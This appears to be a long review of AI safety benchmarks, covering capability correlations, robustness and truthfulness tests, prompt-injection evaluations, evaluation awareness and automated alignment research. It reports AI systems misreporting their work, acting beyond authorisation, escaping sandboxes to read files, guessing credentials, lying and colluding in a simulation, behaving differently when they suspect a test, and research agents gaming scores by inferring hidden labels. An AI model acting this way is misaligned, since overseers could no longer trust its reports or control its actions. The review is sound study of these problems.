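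Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for setting priorities in machine learning. For most areas, they list plausible arguments that a topic is and isn't separate from capability, then show that only data can answer the question. This is a fair warning against trusting clever arguments about untested systems. But Hendrycks wrote the arguments on both sides, and the team did not ask alignment researchers to predict the correlations beforehand. The study therefore shows that plausible arguments can be made for either answer, but it doesn't measure how well experts predict the correlations.

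### What readers objected to

One reader of the post questioned the use of correlation. A benchmark lends itself to safetywashing if its score rises a lot with capability, and a correlation doesn't show how much it rises. Suppose the truthfulness scores of the four invented models were 60.0, 60.2, 60.9 and 60.7. The correlation would still be 0.8 because their order would be unchanged, but a gain of less than one point would be too small to advertise. The reader suggested reporting the slope of the line, or how widely scores vary between models.

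One of the paper's authors largely agreed, saying they had used correlation to have one standard measure for every benchmark and hadn't thought hard about slopes. The author added that if scores barely vary, a method aimed at the safety problem itself may well stand out clearly, because growth in capability can't hide its effect. This usually holds in practice, though not always. Scores can also vary little for the uninteresting reason that most models score close to 100%, as they did on MoralChoice, a test of moral judgement.

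Another reader objected that the correlations describe only the models companies happened to release. Newer models are usually more capable, and their developers have had more safety research to draw on, so capability and safety scores could rise together without one causing the other. If developers start removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive even though the test hasn't changed. Someone could also make a benchmark look independent of capability by choosing which models to include.

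The author accepted in the reply that the correlations aren't intrinsic to a benchmark and don't establish a cause, but called them a practical starting point for finding out which problems will persist as models grow. An earlier draft grouped models by the training techniques their developers used, and the author thought the method made most sense within one such group, or even one family of models. The difference in jailbreak results between chat and base models supports this view. It also means a correlation measured on one generation of models can become outdated as soon as developers change how they train.

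A footnote in the post gives the example of TruthfulQA, whose scores correlated less with capability among weaker models than among the stronger ones in the study. The footnote suggests that sycophancy may follow the same pattern, which would mean that a problem the study recommends working on could later improve with scale.

### Evidence from newer models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit from July 2026, comes close to repeating the study on newer models. It tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools. It measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ren and colleagues had found that GPQA was also used as a safety benchmark, because researchers use it in experiments on supervising stronger models. They found a correlation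 of 0.78 between GPQA scores and capability.

In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether the agent's behaviour was unsafe. The correlation with MMLU again depended on the metric. It was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly calls safe. The official metric is the F1 score, which combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right, and its correlation was 0.76. Yet a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. An F1 score can therefore correlate with capability across models and still be easy to raise without any judgement.

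Behaviour again correlated with capability differently than knowledge did. Wang and colleagues put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. More capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but they tended to be better at handling retail customers' requests, with a correlation of 0.60.

Some of the audit's correlations changed a great deal as the sample grew. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 on the first nine models but 0.16 on 20. R-Judge and another benchmark, AgentHarm, had a correlation of −0.64 on seven models, an apparent trade-off, but 0.02 on 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Designers who follow Ren and colleagues' advice to report a new benchmark's capabilities correlation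 could easily give the wrong impression if they test only half a dozen models.

The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also cites preliminary evidence from several groups that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more when they act on their own. Several groups also found that agents take actions they recognise as unsafe, which may be why scores for recognising harm and scores for avoiding it diverge.

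The broad pattern seems to hold for models up to 2025, with scores on tests of knowledge and recognition tending to follow capability and scores on tests of behaviour often not doing so. The newer work covers different benchmarks, and its narrower measure of capability leaves out planning and tool use. It doesn't settle whether sycophancy still gets worse as models improve.

### What 210 safety benchmarks have in common

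A benchmark can be independent of general capability and still have little to do with harm in the real world, which is the main concern of the review by Yu and colleagues. They collected papers from six sources, including the main machine learning conferences and two conferences on ethics and fairness, as well as from a preprint server. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with words such as safety, alignment, fairness, privacy and adversarial. After removing papers that didn't introduce a safety benchmark, they labelled the rest in batches.

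They collected benchmarks until new batches no longer revealed new kinds of method. That seemed to happen at about 160, and they continued to 210 to make sure. Two of them first labelled ten benchmarks separately and compared their answers to agree on definitions. Then one person labelled each benchmark and another checked it. Collecting benchmarks this way is good for finding the range of practices, but it doesn't produce a random sample, so the percentages describe these 210 and not necessarily the whole field. The search terms also brought in work on bias and privacy that has little to do with alignment.

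While 170 benchmarks test only for failures specified in advance, 33 search for new examples of a known kind of failure, for instance by automatically generating new jailbreaks. Five test for problems that researchers know from other areas of machine learning but seldom treat as safety problems, such as how a system handles data unlike its training data. Only two look for failures that nobody anticipated.

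Other shortcomings concern how the benchmarks measure the failures they do cover:

| Shortcoming | Share of the 210 | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The designers don't say which risks the test leaves out | 66% | Publish the blind spots and the assumed conditions of use |
| The main result is a pass or fail rate | 79% | Weight failures by how often they would occur and how severe they are |
| Nothing ties the definitions to an established framework, regulation or social standard | 62% | State whose values define harm and how the score relates to it |
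| The test uses a fixed set of data | 89% | Record model versions and sources of randomness, and revise the test over time |
| The model answers isolated, single messages | 68% | Draw test cases from real conversations |

Yu and colleagues describe the weak link between benchmarks and reality as a proxy of a proxy. Designers first turn an idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's replies to a number. If a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users don't necessarily encounter half as much harm, because nobody has established how the score relates to the harm they encounter.

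Engineers multiply an estimated load by a safety factor to allow for what they don't know. Yu and colleagues propose treating the failure rate on a benchmark as a lower bound on the rate in use and multiplying it by a similar margin. With a hypothetical margin of ten, a model that fails one test in 1,000 would be treated as if it failed one in 100. The margin is difficult to choose, and they would base it on expert judgement and on how much risk a particular use can tolerate.

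They apply their advice to AIR 2024, a benchmark based on eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Its coverage is good, since the most comprehensive of three earlier benchmarks covers only 71% of its detailed risk categories. But AIR 2024 uses single messages, most of which a language model wrote, and reports refusal rates without margins of error. A company could use it to check compliance with a policy, but the refusal rate wouldn't show how often the company's product would cause harm.

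The review mentions that safety scores may mostly reflect capability, citing Ren and colleagues, but none of its ten recommendations is to report a capabilities correlation. A low correlation would not fix any of the problems in the table, so someone who wants to use a safety benchmark as a research target has to check both the correlation and those problems.

Several of the remedies also conflict with Hendrycks's rules for a popular benchmark (one overall number, no human graders, no updates). Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to treat different harms separately, involve the people affected, and be revised regularly. These changes would make a benchmark better at diagnosing risk but harder to hill-climb on. They also recommend freezing each version, which would let researchers compare methods on it before moving to the next. Freezing wouldn't make the tests cheaper, and Yu and colleagues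 acknowledge that more realistic evaluations could widen the gap between well-funded research groups and the rest.

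## What happened to safety benchmarks once people optimised them

According to Yu and colleagues, benchmarks have become the most common response to the risks of AI, and several are now old enough to have a track record. Some attracted few competitors. On others, scores rose substantially, and researchers later ran harder tests to check whether the improvement was real.

### Test beds for learning agents

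DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) consists of eight small grids, each with its own safety problem. The agent learns from a reward, but the designers judge it by a separate performance score that it never sees. On one grid, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square. Taking the shortcut reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score. DeepMind trained two standard learning algorithms, and both learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away.

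Researchers used the grids mainly to illustrate new methods, such as ways to stop an agent from causing side effects. DeepMind set up no leaderboard, so there is no record score to compare with the 2017 failures. A ranking would have meant little, because the grids are tiny and the right behaviour on each is known. Anyone could write a program that plays all eight perfectly without learning anything about safety.

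OpenAI's Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), was much easier to compete on. Simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Contact with a hazard adds to a running total, which the agent should keep below 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps. At launch, agents that ignored the hazards earned the most reward, and those that stayed near the limit earned much less. A more elaborate method designed to respect such limits often broke them.

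Safety Gym became a standard test in research on learning under constraints. OpenAI stopped updating the code, and a group at Peking University released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023. *SafeDreamer* (2023) reports agents that commit almost no safety violations on its tasks, because they learn a model of their surroundings and use it to plan. This gain came from a new method, as proponents of benchmarks would hope. But the benchmark's designers had already decided what counted as harm and programmed the simulator to count it, the step that alignment researchers find hardest.

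### Image robustness

An attacker can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier names the wrong object. Researchers measure resistance to such attacks with robust accuracy, usually on the CIFAR-10 pictures:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the picture, which may move each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The bracket is 1 if the classifier still gives the right answer. Because of the minimum, a picture counts as correct only if no permitted change fools the classifier. Nobody can search all the changes for a large network, so researchers estimate the score by running an attack. A weak attack misses harmful changes, so this estimate can overstate a network's true robustness but not understate it.

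Many early defences scored well because they were tested against weak attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven deprived the usual attacks of the information they rely on but left the classifier's weakness in place. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the developers of most of these had tried to test them against attacks designed for them.

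Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. When they ran it on more than 50 published models, all but one had lower robust accuracy than their makers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started the same year. RobustBench excludes some kinds of defence, such as those that behave randomly, because AutoAttack is less reliable on them.

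The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for some of the main advances on CIFAR-10.

| Year | Work | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Madry and colleagues | 44.0% | Training on attacked images |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 53.1% | A better balance between ordinary and robust accuracy |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 65.9% | Larger networks and extra photographs |
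| 2023 | Wang and colleagues (image generation) | 70.7% | Millions of synthetic images |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.7% | Better use of compute, data and network size |

This is the best example of a safety benchmark doing what its proponents promised. The gains on that test were real but slow, at about five points a year, and most of the later ones came from more data and computation.

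In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness depends on network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. They found that earlier record holders had used compute inefficiently. By allocating it better, they beat the previous record with 20% less training computation, then trained a larger model that reached about 74% robustness. But they predict from their formulas that robustness will level off near 90%, and that scaling alone cannot practicably raise it far above the new record.

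They also showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy, too, would level off near 90%. Some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels, so part of the remaining error came from the benchmark itself. Later in 2024, a technique called MeanSparse, which suppresses small fluctuations inside a trained network, raised the reported record to 75.3%.

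The threat RobustBench measures is also narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 against focusing too heavily on small pixel changes. Someone disguising malicious software, for example, only needs it to get past the detector, so they have no reason to make it look almost identical to a harmless program.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed *TruthfulQA* to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Its 817 questions include whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. People answered 94% of them truthfully, and the best model answered 58%. Larger models were generally less truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a version with 125 million, presumably because larger models are better at imitating what people write, including their mistakes.

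Training on human feedback reversed much of this. Meta reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that its largest model gave answers both truthful and informative 50.2% of the time after pretraining and 64.1% after training as a chat assistant. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 but improved greatly after training on feedback. Ren and colleagues found that by 2024 the multiple-choice score rose with general capability across chat models.

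Researchers also optimized for the test directly. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) finds directions in a model's internal activity that are associated with true statements, and shifts the activity along them while the model writes. This raised one small chat model's truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. The gains were much smaller on other sets of factual questions.

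*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, January 2025) shows that simple rules about the answer options can score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without using the questions. A new version of the benchmark, released in response, removes the clues those rules relied on. The paper doesn't show that language models had used the rules, but it does mean that a score of 80% on the old version is no evidence of truthfulness.

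Developers have since measured whether a model tells the truth separately from whether it knows the truth. MASK, a newer benchmark, establishes what a model believes and then tests whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than other recent Claude models. The model would claim that the Moon landing was faked when the developer told it to, even though it recognised in its reasoning that the claim was false and judged it "low-harm". People can disagree about how serious this is, since they also ask models for fiction, but the fault comes from the model's willingness to follow instructions.

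### Removing dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both a test and a method for lowering a model's score on it. The method, called RMU, disturbs a model's internal activity on hazardous topics and is designed to leave it unchanged on others. The table shows the effect on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. All three tests offer four answers to each question, so guessing scores 25%.

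| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.1% | 57.1% |

By these figures, the problem was nearly solved when the benchmark was released. Later tests, including those in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), showed that much of the supposedly removed knowledge was still in the model.

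In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers instead filtered hazardous biology out of the data before training a model, and the resulting gap in the model's knowledge was much harder to reverse. This suggests that WMDP was useful for comparing approaches if researchers also tested whether low scores lasted.

### The SafeBench prizes

The Center for AI Safety tried to get more safety benchmarks made by offering prizes for them. Its SafeBench competition, funded by Schmidt Sciences, opened in March 2024 and closed to entries in February 2025. The center's *USD250k in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement* listed three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Only benchmarks released after the competition opened could win, and each had to distinguish clearly between safety and capability.

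The competition received nearly a hundred entries. According to the Center for AI Safety's April 2025 newsletter announcing the winners, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to evaluate the measurements.

| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
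| Cybench | $50,000 | Hacking skill, on 40 professional-level puzzles |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Attacks that plant hidden triggers in a model |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Skill at exploiting 40 critical flaws in web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether jailbreaks for text also work on models that read images |
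| Poser | $20,000 | Methods that detect deceptive models from their internals |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its circumstances |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Skill at finding errors in biology laboratory protocols |

Half of the winners (Cybench, CVE-Bench, the Situational Awareness Dataset and BioLP-bench) measure potentially dangerous abilities. They are diagnostic, so they are of little use to anyone trying to solve alignment by raising a score.

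Cybench had the clearest influence. By the time it won, the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had used it to test leading models. At its launch in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of the puzzles without help. Anthropic later tested its models on 35 of the 40 puzzles, and hugobowne's summary of the results gives single-attempt success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The gain probably came mostly from general progress in reasoning and in using software tools, though outsiders can't rule out targeted training. Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated, and its September 2026 system card relies on harder tests. Even when nobody games a diagnostic test, it becomes less useful once its scores no longer distinguish the strongest models.

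### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

AgentDojo is the prize winner closest to a hill-climbing benchmark for safety. It has 97 realistic tasks and over 600 security test cases, and it tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page for an AI agent to read. AgentDojo reported in 2024 that attacks on the best agents succeeded less than 25% of the time, and that adding a program to detect attacks reduced this to 8%.

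In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*) tried new attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 12 published defences of language models. The original papers for most of these defences claimed that almost no attacks got through, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Researchers on image robustness had documented the same pattern seven years earlier.

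Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 warns that fixed collections of attacks give "a false sense of security", and includes results from two versions of an attacking program called Shade. The security company Gray Swan trained both versions on the 40 coding scenarios that it later used for the test. The newer version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before answering and Anthropic had switched off its specific protections against prompt injection.

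| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 went from second safest to least safe. Image classifiers kept their ranking on a fresh test because the new pictures were harder for all of them in much the same way. But an attacker who trains for longer looks for particular weaknesses, which differ between models, so the ranking can change.

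When a request looks like hacking, Fable 5.1's safety filters pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all the newer attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came from the older model's answers. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Anthropic also calls the setup deliberately permissive, since real attackers don't know the exact situation in advance and can't make 200 attempts without risking detection. With the extra protections on, the newer attacker's success rate fell to 12.8% for Fable 5.1 and 18.2% for Opus 5.

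AgentDojo has also helped researchers develop a defence that doesn't depend on guessing the attacks. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues separate the user's instructions from the data an agent reads, so that text in the data cannot change which actions the agent takes. They used AgentDojo to measure how much usefulness an agent loses with this defence. Their system solved 77% of the benchmark's tasks with a proof of security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The proof covers only the policies the designers wrote down, but a cleverer attacker can't overturn it the way the newer Shade overturned earlier scores.

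### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave better because it notices that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. DeepMind's gridworld agents had a very simple version of it, since they cheated only when they could see that the supervisor was away.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against acting covertly, such as by withholding important information from users. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In one experimental training run, the rate at which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose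 from 2% to 20.6%.

How much this matters depends on how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Let $a$ be the share of tests that the model recognises, $u$ its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises nothing, and $w$ its rate when it does. The measured rate is

$$m = (1-a)\,u + a\,w.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate is 9.8%. The measured rate falls to 7.9% if it recognises 20.6% of tests and to 1% if it recognises 90%, although its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed. By the same calculation, a rise in awareness from 2% to 20.6% would by itself reduce o3's 13% rate only to about 10.5%. So most of the fall to 0.4% must have another cause, unless the models recognised far more tests than they mentioned.

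OpenAI and Apollo did find that the models' awareness of being tested affected their behaviour. Covert behaviour increased when they altered the models' reasoning to remove the suspicion of a test, and decreased when they strengthened it. Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, also in September 2025. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model said it might be in a test, and it behaved somewhat worse when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that belief.

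Newer measurements disagree with each other. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 said more often than Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Mythos Preview that it suspected it was being tested. One of Anthropic's automated tools gave the opposite result, which Anthropic thought was wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique by an outside reader, argues that the card still underestimates awareness, because monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. The critique also says that most of the AI evaluators belong to the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

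Anthropic reports that in its automated audit, Mythos 5.1 suspected it was being tested about as often as earlier models did. Anthropic also measured a related habit, in which the model reasoned during training about who or what would grade its work, although the task mentioned no grader. This happened in most of the long coding exercises at the start of reinforcement learning, but in only about 5% of the alignment exercises at the end.

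Anthropic also examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates internal activity into words, and found that the model had suspected it was being tested without saying so. In some cases the model thought the situation was fake and failed a test of refusal anyway. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look worse as well as better, so developers can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the measured one.

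### What pre-release tests caught and missed

Anthropic has compared its own alignment tests with what its models later did. Its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as very low. A week later, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In August it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low. It thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but it was less certain of them.

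Anthropic acknowledges in the September card that outside evaluators caught these incidents and its internal evaluations did not. Its main internal test is an automated audit in which one AI model probes another in about 4,100 sessions, based on roughly 2,100 scenarios, and a judge scores the results on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Anthropic lists the audit's weak spots, including very long tasks, groups of agents working together, and tasks that a model can't complete without leaving its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Anthropic has since added a measure of escape attempts. It also says the audit's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, the same limit the ImageNet retests showed.

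In a milder case, an outside partner testing Fable 5.1 found that in one of thousands of trials the model had used a flaw in the sandbox to read files it should not have seen. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had already done the same thing without anyone noticing. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the evaluation.

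Anthropic's training environments had a similar weakness. Some computer-use tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. Staff noticed this early in the training run and built new tasks to test whether the habit carried over. Every Claude model they tried looked for credentials in every run. Anthropic had checked the environments beforehand, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find the shortcuts. It flagged about half of its computer-use environments as rewarding or allowing such behaviour, and removed them from future training until it could improve them. The habit transferred to new tasks more easily than Inference-Time Intervention's gains in truthfulness did.

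*Alignment and Safety Benchmarks are Cope, and Bring Complacency*, a post by edwardf8, a blogger new to the field, makes a similar comparison for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic described the model's safety profile as at least as good as that of any other leading model. Andon Labs then had it run a simulated vending business, where it lied to suppliers, colluded on prices and promised refunds that it chose not to pay. But the simulation was also a test, and the model had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The comparison shows that a model can do well on one set of tests and badly on another, but not that benchmark scores fail to predict behaviour in real use.

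In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because internal tests showed more deception than in its predecessor. This is a clear recent case of a laboratory acting on a problem its tests had found. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond what users had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

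The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI had been trying to fix what it calls laziness, where a model stops before the job is done, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. A single score averaging the two could have risen while the model became less safe. The press accounts don't include scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or how strict the bar was. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists OpenAI's other incidents of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but does not compare them with earlier test results.

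OpenAI plans to find the cause of the problem, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If the training tasks resemble the tests that stopped the release, OpenAI will need tests that the model has not trained on.

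## Experiments in which AI agents optimised alignment metrics

In 2026 researchers associated with Anthropic ran the two most direct experiments so far on the strong version of the argument, that metrics and compute can solve alignment problems. They gave AI agents an alignment score to raise, left them to work for days, and then tried the highest-scoring methods on tests the agents had not optimised for.

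### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The first experiment, which Wen and colleagues published in April 2026, concerned weak-to-strong supervision. The teacher was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The teacher labelled the training examples, with many mistakes, and the training method had to use those labels to bring out what the student already knew. A student that copied its teacher would learn the mistakes too.

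The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let $a_{\text{weak}}$ be the teacher's accuracy, $a_{\text{strong}}$ the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels, and $a_{\text{method}}$ its accuracy when it trains on the teacher's labels with the method under test. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{method}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}}.$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and a student trained on correct labels gets 80%. A method that brings the student to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. The researchers kept the correct labels from the agents.

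Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. In the invented example, the two results would mean accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

The agents had some advantages over the researchers. They could invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones, and they worked for 800 hours, several times what two people can work in a week. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues concede made the test set in effect a validation set. Some of the 0.97 is therefore probably luck that the agents selected for. PGR magnifies luck because it divides by the gap between teacher and student. With a gap of 20 points, two lucky points of accuracy add 0.1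 to the score. Luck of that size would still explain only a small part of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97.

Each agent had its own isolated workspace, and the agents shared a forum for findings and a store of code. The researchers didn't tell them what steps to follow, because agents with a fixed workflow had done worse in earlier trials, but they did give each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that without these directions, the agents soon crowded onto a few ideas and their final score was lower, at almost triple the human score.

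Most of the winning ideas were simple enough for people to follow. One method estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, partly from which answer the untrained student rated more likely, then trained the student on corrected labels. It scored 0.78. Another scored 0.75 by training only on the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped replies internally. Wen and colleagues describe the second idea as alien, and say that agents succeeded in many directions they had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the ability to guess which ideas will work.

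### New datasets and a production model

Wen and colleagues applied two ideas that the agents had found on the chat data to two other tasks, judging whether mathematical solutions are correct and whether code is correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the best human-tuned result. The second idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's own first guesses, which are much less accurate for code.

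They also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

Accounts of this trial differ on which idea it tested. *Automated Alignment Researchers* says the trial tested the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method's effect "vanished" in production. But Wen and colleagues say it tested the label-correcting method, which scored 0.78 on the small models. If they are right, nobody has reported trying the method that scored 0.97 on a production model. The trial is the experiment's only evidence about a model that people use, but it is weak evidence that such ideas fail at scale, because it covered one method on one dataset and the researchers had only a crude way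 of measuring the large model's preferences.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some exploited patterns in the data that correlated with correct answers. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher. On coding tasks, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Other agents trained many copies of a model with different random starting points and kept the one that scored best by chance, or worked out some of the hidden labels from small changes in the score the server returned.

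None of the researchers had predicted any of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and did the same things.

Anthropic says it detected the gamed entries and disqualified them. The researchers ran the main search on the chat data because it was the hardest to game, and kept mathematics and coding for testing transfer. They had included harder test questions from other sources to catch shortcuts, but on mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on these questions too. Both sets contained the patterns, so a held-out test from the same kind of source could not reveal them. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend letting agents work on several datasets at once and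 testing the results on entirely new ones.

### Ten alignment failures at once

The second experiment followed that advice and used a task closer to the work developers do when they correct a model's faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten alignment failures in small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

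For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and checked for forbidden steps, such as copying answers from a stronger model or using test data. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. It then submitted the trained model, rather than a list of predictions, to a separate scoring program so that it could not work out hidden labels from the score.

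The agents never saw the test questions, although they knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve. For each benchmark $b$, the measure of success was the share of the distance to a perfect score that the method covered:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

If the untrained model scores 0.50 and the trained one 0.90, the method has closed 0.8 of the gap to a perfect score. If the trained model scores below the untrained one, the result is negative. PGR is similar, but it measures the gap to what the model could do with correct labels.

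Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third, the arithmetic mean is 0.53, but the geometric mean is the cube root of $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0$, which is 0. If the method closed 0.1 on the third, the geometric mean would be 0.4. An agent therefore gains little from perfecting its easiest benchmark while neglecting another.

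The table gives the result of the best method for each failure, and the held-out test on which Chen and colleagues then tried it.

| Failure | Share of gap closed | What the held-out test contains |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures that reward unethical choices |
| Deception | 82% | New situations that give the model a reason to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Attacks on an agent that uses tools |
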